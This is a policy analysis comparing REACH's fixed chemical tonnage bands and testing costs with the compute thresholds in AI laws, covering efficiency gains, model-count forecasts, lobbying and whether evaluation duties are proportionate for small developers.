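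The European Commission published the first part in October 2020, more than six years late. Its *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) explains some of the delay. Consultants reported in 2014 and 2017, before the last registration deadline in 2018, so they didn't know which substances companies would register and had to simulate the dossiers by computer. A third study could use real dossiers.

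By the end of 2019 companies had registered 9,520 substances at 1 to 10 tonnes. For 256 of these, they had supplied only physical and chemical data. The other 9,264 divide as follows:

| Substances with full Annex VII data | Number | Known CMR substances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes | 5,744 | 85 | 1.5% |
| Also registered above 10 tonnes | 3,520 | 209 | 5.9% |

Substances also registered above 10 tonnes are four times as likely to be known CMR substances as those that are not. They may be more dangerous on average, but companies also have to look harder for CMR effects in the higher bands. The figure of 85 is therefore probably too low, and a review that uses it to estimate the benefit of further duties will underestimate that benefit.

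The Commission postponed the other half of the review, on substances not known to be CMR, and planned to combine it with a review under Article 138(3) of the studies required in the lowest band.

In 2022 the European Commission asked the public about both issues. It acknowledged that the data companies file at low and medium tonnages do not fully reveal the most serious hazards. It asked whether the risks at 1 to 10 tonnes justified more studies and a safety assessment, and whether any new requirements should rely on non-animal methods by default, even if the results were less complete. One question asked whether people agreed that more data would bring four kinds of benefit, but it listed no costs, so the answers could not show whether people thought the benefits justified them.

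### How the revision stalled

The consultation was part of a full revision of REACH that the Commission had announced in 2020, mainly to protect health and the environment better. By 2025 its priorities were simpler rules and a more competitive industry. Kostić and Koekkoek (2025), two members of the Dutch parliament who interviewed the main parties, write in *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* that Cefic had been willing to make concessions on low tonnages a few years earlier, but was much less so by then.

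However, the Commission had not adopted all of Cefic's requests. In April 2025 the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of campaign groups, compared the requests with the Commission's draft plans. EEB's *CEFIC ASKS INCLUDED IN COMMISSIONS PROPOSALS SHARED DURING CARACAL 54 MEETING* (2025) marks the request for lower data requirements as not included, and a request to drop some animal tests as partly included. EEB opposed these requests, so it had no reason to understate how many the Commission had accepted.

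On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version of the proposal. In October Commissioner Roswall told environment ministers that she had no timeline for a second version, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*. In April 2026 she dropped the proposal. Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*, quotes her as saying that the Commission had decided "to not open REACH at this point", which leaves room for a later attempt.

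*Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reported in September that it was unclear which changes to the annexes the Commission would pursue instead. One candidate, the mixture assessment factor, would allow for people's exposure to several chemicals at once and leave the tonnage bands unchanged. The Commission could also still require more studies at 1 to 10 tonnes, but it would have to reopen Article 14 to require a safety assessment below 10 tonnes. After twelve years of overdue reviews, the extension that Article 138(1) required the Commission to consider is therefore further away than it was in 2022.

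Britain has its own version of REACH, which sets deadlines for submitting data according to tonnage and hazard. In December 2025 the government confirmed plans to move these deadlines from 2026, 2028 and 2030 to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

### Who can change a compute threshold

| Threshold | Where the number is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| REACH tonnage bands | Articles of the law | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
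| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Article 51 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| EU AI Act, 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines | Commission |
| California, 10^26 | Statute | State legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York, 10^26 | Statute | State legislature |
| South Korea, 10^26 FLOP | Implementing decree | Government |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the power.

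As of December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have used this power. The closest it came to a revision was with the lower threshold, for general-purpose models. It consulted on 10^22 FLOP in April 2025 and settled on 10^23 in July. It could make this tenfold change in three months because the number is only its own interpretation of the Act's definition.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature can ignore its advice. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new threshold by regulation. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, but an agency normally can't change a number in a statute by rule unless the statute allows it.

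AI legislators have thus mostly done the opposite of the REACH legislators. Under REACH, the European Commission can change which studies are required, but not the tonnages that trigger them. Under the EU's AI Act, it can change the compute threshold that triggers the systemic-risk duties, but the main duties are set out in the Act's articles.

### How quickly the same computation buys more

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then estimated how much less compute developers needed each year to reach the same level of capability. The answer was about a sixth as much. If a capability takes *C*₀ FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

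$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

On this estimate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. A capability that first appears at California's threshold could appear in models below the EU's threshold about 15 months later. If the Commission proposed a new threshold and the Parliament took the full six months to examine it, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by almost 60% during that time.

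The rate is uncertain. In an earlier paper, Ho and other researchers estimated that it was nearer threefold a year, which would mean the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 takes about 25 months. The gains also differ between small and large training runs. But no plausible rate would keep a compute threshold accurate for as long as the tonnage bands have gone unchanged. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the problem already affects California's threshold.

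Tonnage has no such drift. The share of each tonne that reaches people changes when companies contain a substance better or start using it in products like hand cream. But that share rises for some substances and falls for others, so the Commission couldn't correct for the change by moving a band that applies to all of them.

### How many models cross a fixed threshold

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower compute thresholds every year, but *Training Compute Thresholds* also gives reasons to raise them. As computation gets cheaper, more companies with modest resources cross a fixed threshold, and supervising them all costs more. Regulators may also learn that models just above the threshold pose little risk. Society may become better at withstanding attacks, so that an ability alarming in one year matters less a few years later.

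Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They used a database of notable AI models, fitted their method to those from 2017 to 2023, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They projected the total amount of computation used for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the first three times the weight of the second, which yields about 4.1-fold.
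2. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go on answering users, experiments and other work.
3. They estimated the size of the largest training run. In past years it had usually taken between a tenth and a half of all the computation that went into training released models.
4. They divided the remainder between smaller models in the same proportions as before. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest had used 90% of the training compute.

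| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. A simplified version of their method shows why. Suppose that the largest run in a year uses *M* FLOP, which is a share *s* of all training compute, and that models ten times as large get ten times as much of the total. The number of new models above a threshold *a* is then

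$$N = \frac{\ln(M/a)}{s}$$

If the largest run in a year uses 10^27 FLOP, or 16% of the total, about 29 new models exceed 10^25 FLOP that year. If the next year's largest run is four times as big and uses the same share, there are 37.

These numbers aren't a forecast of how many models the AI Act will cover. They include models released only in China, as well as image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. But the database leaves out less prominent models, and the forecast excludes companies that modify another company's models.

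Evidence since April 2025 supports the forecast's first step better than its later ones. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, close to the rate the forecast assumes for the whole industry. But the forecast also assumes that the largest training runs grow along with total compute, and Anthropic has used much of its extra compute for other things. If other developers have done the same, the forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by 2028 looks too high.

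A reliable count for late 2026 is hard to make because developers rarely publish their training compute. Kaplan wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated this figure for Claude models, so a count based on such estimates could be too high. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk should eventually give a better count for Europe.

### Thresholds that move with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year meeting it from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Under this threshold, *M*/*a* in the simplified formula is always 10, so the number of models depends only on the share the largest run takes. If that share is 16%, the number is about 14, whether the run uses 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

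That would help a regulator plan its staffing. But a model can leave the category because somebody else trained a bigger one. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP and a company has a model trained with 2 × 10^25. If a rival then trains a model with 10^27, the threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26 and the first company's duties end, although its model is as capable as before. The company also can't tell where the threshold is unless its rivals disclose their training compute.

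The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in January 2025, used a partly relative threshold. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best model that anyone could download. This made sense for exports, since there is little point in restricting a model's weights when a better model is free. But the existence of a better free model would be a poor reason to stop testing a model for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, so nobody learned how well the exemption worked.

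The choice between the two kinds of threshold matters a great deal, because they move in opposite directions. The table starts each at 10^25 FLOP and assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year while the largest run grows fourfold:

| What the threshold keeps constant | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of computation | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
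| The capability of a model at the threshold | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| The distance from the largest run | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After three years, the last two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 14,000. By then, the threshold that tracks capability has fallen below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A training run of that size would cost about $65,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier, so university departments that trained such models would have to run the same evaluations as OpenAI.

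Article 51(3) does not make clear whether the Commission should lower or raise the compute threshold, and the Act's text could support either. The article's reference to better algorithms suggests a lower threshold. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises as those models improve.

### Stability, accuracy and lobbying

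That freedom matters because companies will try to influence how the Commission uses it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which found that members of the Commission had met industry 93 times and civil society 14 times. Companies therefore had far more opportunities to make their case, but the count doesn't prove that the meetings stopped the REACH revision. The rejection by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board and pressure from member states, notably Germany, are also plausible causes.

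REACH's fixed bands have blocked improvements, but they have also been hard to weaken. If the Commission wanted to spare small companies, it could not raise the one-tonne limit to five on its own. Under the AI Act, it could propose raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the change would take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objected in time. There would be a reasonable case for the change, since the Commission's small staff can't examine 165 models closely. But on Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk.

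Stable thresholds also matter more to chemical companies than to AI developers. A chemical company may sell the same substance for decades, and a change to the 1 to 10 tonne band could affect thousands of existing registrations at once. AI developers replace their leading models much more often. They still need notice of a new threshold because they plan large training runs months ahead, and the Commission could give it by applying the threshold only to runs that begin after a certain date. Keeping the threshold accurate matters more in AI, because a number that suited the models of 2023 can be badly wrong by 2026.

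A regular review is not enough to keep the number accurate. Article 138 set review dates, but the Commission missed them by years, and this did not change the bands. California's yearly recommendations could also have no effect, since the legislature doesn't have to vote on them. Legislators could instead make change the default, for example by having the threshold fall by a set factor each year unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it. Companies would then lobby over the factor, but they would have to do so in public and before they knew which of their future models it would affect. The rule would also need a floor, because a threshold of 10^25 that fell sixfold a year would reach 10^23 in about two years and seven months.

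## Cost proportionality in chemical and AI evidence duties

A university department that trains a model for $65,000 can't spend $2 million evaluating it. If the law requires the evaluation, the department won't train the model. Whether that is a loss depends on how useful and how dangerous the model would have been. Regulators usually deal with this problem through a principle of proportionality, under which evidence should cost no more than the likely risk justifies and no more than the regulated activity can bear.

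Cost proportionality under REACH involves two tests, one of the risk from a substance and its uses and another of the burden on the company that sells it. In its 2022 consultation on REACH, the European Commission wrote that requirements vary with tonnage to keep the effects on business "proportional to the likely risks of chemicals". It also said that REACH requires so little at 1 to 10 tonnes in order to lighten the burden further, particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

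Let *K* be the yearly cost of the evidence, *B* the yearly value of the harm it is likely to prevent, and *P* the yearly profit from the product before the company pays for any evidence. The two tests are then

$$K \le B \quad \text{(the risk justifies the cost)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad K \le P \quad \text{(the company can pay)}$$

The importer of the hand-cream ingredient sells 2 tonnes a year. If it earns €5,000 a tonne, *P* is €10,000. At an invented price of €150,000, spread over ten years, a repeated-dose study costs €15,000 a year, which is more than the importer can pay. But people rub the cream into their skin every day, and the study might easily prevent more than €15,000 of harm a year. Both results are reversed for the intermediate in sealed tanks. A company that makes 5,000 tonnes a year at €200 profit a tonne earns €1 million a year and could easily pay for the same study, but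 hardly anyone comes into contact with the substance, so the study would probably prevent less harm than it costs.

REACH uses tonnage for both tests. This works when a large volume brings both exposure and revenue, and fails when the two come apart.

### What the evidence costs in each band

ECHA's *Practical considerations before testing* gives indicative prices for Annex VII tests. The single-dose study in rats costs about €1,500, the bacterial mutation test €3,500, the water flea test €5,200 and a skin allergy test on live animals €7,100. With the tests for skin and eye damage, the total is about €21,400. This excludes the physical and chemical tests, the algae test and the biodegradation test.

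The studies in the higher bands cost far more. In its 2020 review of the low-tonnage rules, the European Commission put a long-term water flea study at about €21,000, a longer fish study at €60,000 and a bioaccumulation study at €62,000. Tests of how a substance breaks down cost €21,000 in water, €55,000 in sediment and €61,000 in soil. A company that needed all six would pay about €280,000, not including a 90-day rat study.

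Governments demand far more safety testing when a product is meant to be toxic. According to the OECD, a "base set" of tests for a new industrial chemical costs €250,000, while testing the active substance in a new pesticide costs €21.5 million, or 86 times as much. The base set is probably comparable to the tests in Annexes VII and VIII. Manufacturers design pesticides to kill and farmers spread them on food crops, so both hazard and exposure justify the difference.

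If a company spreads a study that costs *S* over *T* years of sales at *q* tonnes a year, the study adds

$$\frac{S}{q \times T}$$

to the cost of each tonne. Pelkmans, Schrefler and Gubbels (2013), in *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs*, a note for the European Parliament, reproduce estimates from 2004 that divide testing costs in this way over ten years. Multiplying back gives the total cost that each estimate implies. The table sets these beside the current fees for a company that registers alone, from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025).

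| Band, in tonnes a year | Assumed volume | Testing cost per tonne | Implied total | Standard fee | Fee for a micro firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3 | €404 | €12,000 | €2,078 | €87 |
| 10 to 100 | 30 | €244 | €73,000 | €5,585 | €234 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 300 | €54 | €162,000 | €14,939 | €625 |
| Above 1,000 | 3,000 | €7 | €210,000 | €40,270 | €1,685 |

From the lowest tonnage band to the highest, the volume rises a thousandfold, but the total cost of testing rises only about 17-fold. Testing therefore costs 58 times as much per tonne in the lowest band as in the highest, even though companies in the lowest band do far fewer studies.

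The cost per tonne also falls within each band and then jumps at the next threshold. On the same estimates, testing costs about €1,200 a tonne for a company that sells 1 tonne a year and €120 a tonne for one that sells just under 10. At 10 tonnes, the cost rises to about €730 a tonne, which gives companies an incentive to stay below the threshold.

The pattern is more reliable than the amounts. The six environmental studies above would cost more than the 2004 estimate for a whole testing programme at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, although many companies can use existing data instead. Pelkmans and colleagues also report that the direct costs of REACH had reached about €2.1 billion, compared with the Commission's 2003 estimate of about €1.1 billion. The Commission had expected computer models to save €1.3 billion in testing costs, but they saved almost nothing. It had also overlooked what companies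 would pay each other for access to data.

### Who gets a discount

A micro firm, which in EU law has fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, pays about 4% of the standard ECHA fee. A small firm pays 29% and a medium-sized one 54%. In 2025 the Commission raised the standard fees by 19.5% for inflation but did not change the reduced ones. Companies that register jointly pay a quarter less. Under Article 74(2) of REACH, a company registering a substance at 1 to 10 tonnes pays no fee if it supplies the full Annex VII data. It must claim this waiver when it registers (EUR-Lex, 2025).

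Companies have so far declared their own size, and ECHA has checked afterwards. From February 2027, they will have to prove their size at least two months before they register.

Although these discounts are large in percentage terms, they save firms little money. In the lowest band, a micro firm saves just under €2,000 on the fee but pays the same laboratory prices as any other firm for tests that cost more than €20,000. Pelkmans and colleagues report that many of the small companies and trade associations they interviewed regarded an earlier fee cut as a symbolic gesture. They also cite an estimate that REACH costs a small firm €25,000 to €50,000 in additional staff.

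Britain has stopped linking its registration fee to tonnage. A government press release, *Regulatory fees for British chemicals sector slashed* (2025), announced a new standard fee of £2,222 for every tonnage band, though smaller firms still pay less. Over ten years, the standard fee comes to £74 a tonne for a company that sells 3 tonnes a year and 7 pence a tonne for one that sells 3,000.

### Safety assessments for low-volume carcinogens

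The costs of REACH have been easier to count than its benefits. According to Pelkmans and colleagues, the European Commission's 30-page impact assessment of 2003 contained less than half a page on benefits, and in its 2013 review the Commission expected them to appear only after ten to twenty years. In a later staff document, the Commission recalled that it had been too early to quantify the benefits at the time of an earlier stocktaking.

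Companies don't have to carry out a chemical safety assessment for substances below 10 tonnes a year, even CMR substances such as known carcinogens. Britain and the EU have both tried to weigh the costs of ending that exemption against the benefits.

The British study, *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023), found 262 such substances registered or notified at 1 to 10 tonnes. For 56 of them no company had registered a larger volume, so an assessment would have to start from nothing, at an average of £17,185. For the other 206 it could draw on existing assessments and would cost about £13,515:

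$$56 \times £17{,}185 + 206 \times £13{,}515 \approx £3.7 \text{ million}$$

Most of the money would go on estimating exposure in each use and on asking customers how they use the substance. The total rests on several assumptions:

- Companies that register the same substance share one assessment.
- Every company that carried over an EU registration or notified an import goes on to complete a full British registration. If some give up, the total falls.
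- Payments between companies for existing data count as zero, because the money stays within the economy.
- Each assessment costs as much as the Commission had estimated for the EU.
- No substance needs a full assessment of whether it persists and builds up in living things. That costs about £25,000, but few substances would need it.

Leaving out payments between companies makes sense when the government is estimating what the reform would cost the country. It is less useful for judging whether a small importer could afford to comply, since the importer has to pay even if the money goes to another British company.

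The study described possible benefits, such as safer handling and less illness among workers, but did not estimate their value. It concluded that the benefits could not be weighed against the costs, and proposed no change while the government was redesigning the registration system.

The European Commission had used similar costs in 2020 and recommended the reform. It put the total at almost €5 million for 294 substances, an average of €16,951 each. Valuing a premature death at €4.25 million and a case of cancer at €410,000, it calculated that the assessments would have to prevent two deaths or thirteen cancers across all 294 substances to be worth the money.

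This calculation shows how small a benefit would be enough, but not that the assessments would prevent any deaths. The British study did not use the method because no data linked the assessments to avoided illness. But leaving out the comparison in effect values the benefit at zero, which can't be right for substances known to cause cancer. The Commission's rough comparison is more useful because readers can at least judge whether two deaths is a lot to expect the assessments to prevent.

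The Commission's other argument, that the reform would save businesses money overall, is weaker because it assumes that the supplier's report would replace nearly all of their own risk assessment work. Businesses that use these substances already have to assess the risks to their workers under other laws, at a cost of at least €1,500 each. The reform would cost about €1,261 for each of the 3,952 businesses that would have to contribute to a new assessment. If the supplier's report replaced half of their own work, the businesses would save about €3 million, but the reform would still cost €5 million.

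The Commission found that half of the 929 companies affected would pay less than €1,050, mainly because many of them share substances. For one substance, 188 companies would share the cost. At the other extreme, one company would pay about €115,000. The Commission could not determine the cost at which a company would withdraw its substance.

Of the 929 companies, 82% were large and only 9% were small or micro firms. At least for these substances, the exemption at 1 to 10 tonnes therefore mostly relieves large companies, although the Commission partly justifies it as relief for smaller ones. A large company can sell many products in small amounts, so low tonnage is an unreliable sign that a company can't afford to test.

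### The price of a training run

The computing cost of training a model depends on its training compute *C*, the peak speed *H* of each chip, the share *U* of that speed it achieves, and the hourly price *p* of a chip:

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{C}{3600 \times H \times U} \times p$$

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, assuming, as before, that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), achieves 40% of that speed, and costs $2 an hour. The run would cost about $10 million at $1.50 an hour and about $28 million at $4.

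Evaluation costs are harder to estimate. ECHA can publish a price list because REACH specifies which tests a company needs, while the AI Act leaves most of that choice to the developer. The computing is probably cheap. In the earlier example, the developer of a 200-billion-parameter model used 10^23 FLOP for safety tests, which costs about $140,000 and is enough to generate 250 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

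Staff cost more. Someone has to design the tests, try to make the model misbehave and work out what the results mean. Suppose that ten specialists at $200,000 a year do this, so that the whole evaluation costs a little over $2 million. The salaries are invented, and the figure leaves out security against theft, which could well cost more than the tests. Dividing it by the cost of the run gives the same pattern as testing costs per tonne:

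| Training compute | Where the threshold applies | Cost of the run at $2 an hour | A $2 million evaluation as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | $140,000 | 1,440% |
| 10^24 FLOP | None | $1.4 million | 144% |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, models with systemic risk | $14 million | 14% |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, South Korea | $140 million | 1.4% |

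The EU does not require evaluations for dangerous capabilities at 10^23 FLOP, and the table shows one good reason. In practice, evaluating a smaller model would probably cost less than $2 million, but not ten times less for each tenfold reduction in model size, because specialists take about as long to design a test for a small model as for a large one.

The final run is only part of what a developer spends. The developer in the earlier example spent $12.5 million on pre-training, which used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training, synthetic text, failed experiments and safety tests bring its computing bill to nearly $20 million, and it also has to pay for staff and data. For Anthropic, one of the largest companies, a $2 million evaluation is 0.02% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

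A start-up that copies published methods runs fewer experiments, so its final training run makes up more of its spending. Two companies can therefore train models with the same compute even though one can afford a thousand times as much as the other. Training compute roughly indicates what a company has paid for one model, which is not a very good guide to what it can afford, but a better one than tonnage.

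### Does a compute threshold spare small developers?

Transformer argues that a compute threshold imposes testing only on developers that can afford it, because compute is so closely tied to cost. This is clearly true today at 10^26 FLOP, since a company that can pay $140 million for one training run can also pay for the tests.

This is only partly true at the EU's threshold. A well-funded start-up can raise $14 million for a training run, though a university group can't. A company that modifies someone else's model may become subject to the EU's duties after spending even less. The company in the earlier example that added 4 × 10^24 FLOP would have paid about $5.6 million for computing, and a $2 million evaluation would add more than a third to that cost.

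Transformer's version of the argument also relies on a threshold that rises slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model that costs $14 million to train now would cost $65,000 in three years. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP or rises, a small developer who trains that model in 2029 is exempt, and nobody has to test it, even though companies have to test equally capable models now. If the threshold falls with the cost, the small developer has to pay for an evaluation that costs 30 times as much as the training.

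So a compute threshold can spare small developers and catch dangerous models at the same time only while dangerous capabilities are expensive.

Cheap models may need less testing because new abilities tend to appear first in expensive models, whose developers will already have tested for them. If no leading model of 2026 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, regulators have less reason to worry about a cheap model of similar general ability in 2029. If some could, regulators would know which ability to look for, and the small developer might need one narrow test instead of a full evaluation. This argument is weaker for specialised models, since two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in one field. The small developer also may not have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, even if the leading companies did. Transformer sets aside the question of what to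 do once dangerous capabilities reach smaller models.

### Cheaper evidence or less evidence

The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million at market prices. With the chip assumed above, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million once the hourly price falls below $1.44. A model with the same abilities would then have fallen outside the law because chips had become cheaper. Transformer notes that some versions of the bill also covered models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. It calls this clause "a bit of a fudge" but worth having.

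California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a test based on the developer's revenue instead. The preamble of the EU's AI Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply without excessive cost, but Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk, makes no exception for small companies.

One objection to scaling duties by ability to pay is that a developer's wealth does not show how dangerous its model is. A virus-design model is as dangerous when held by three people with a grant as when held by a company worth billions, and perhaps more so, because the three people probably have no security staff. REACH partly meets this objection, because a micro firm that registers 50 tonnes of a solvent pays a lower fee but must provide the same studies as a large company. California gives developers with less revenue fewer duties, so the public gets less evidence about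 their models.

Regulators have to give some weight to a company's ability to pay. If a duty costs more than a product earns, the company usually withdraws the product without producing the evidence. Withdrawal may be the right outcome for a hazardous solvent with a good substitute, but it would be a worse one for an AI model that academics use to study safety, and it would leave the largest developers with fewer competitors.

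Some companies would settle for more time to register. One company that Pelkmans and colleagues interviewed wanted small firms to be able to sell 10 or 20 tonnes of a new substance for a year before they had to start registering it. For a chemical that harms people only after long exposure, a year's delay at low volume may do little damage. The same delay would be a bad concession for a capable AI model, which can gain millions of users or break into another company's systems within weeks.

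When a product is risky and its maker is poor, the remaining option is for someone else to pay for the testing. AI developers can't share test results the way companies registering the same solvent do, but they could share the tests. A public body could design a standard set once, which is the expensive part, and run it on any small developer's model. Generating the same 250 million answers with a 30-billion-parameter model would cost about $21,000 in computing. The public body would still need specialists to interpret the results, and the Commission has few of them.
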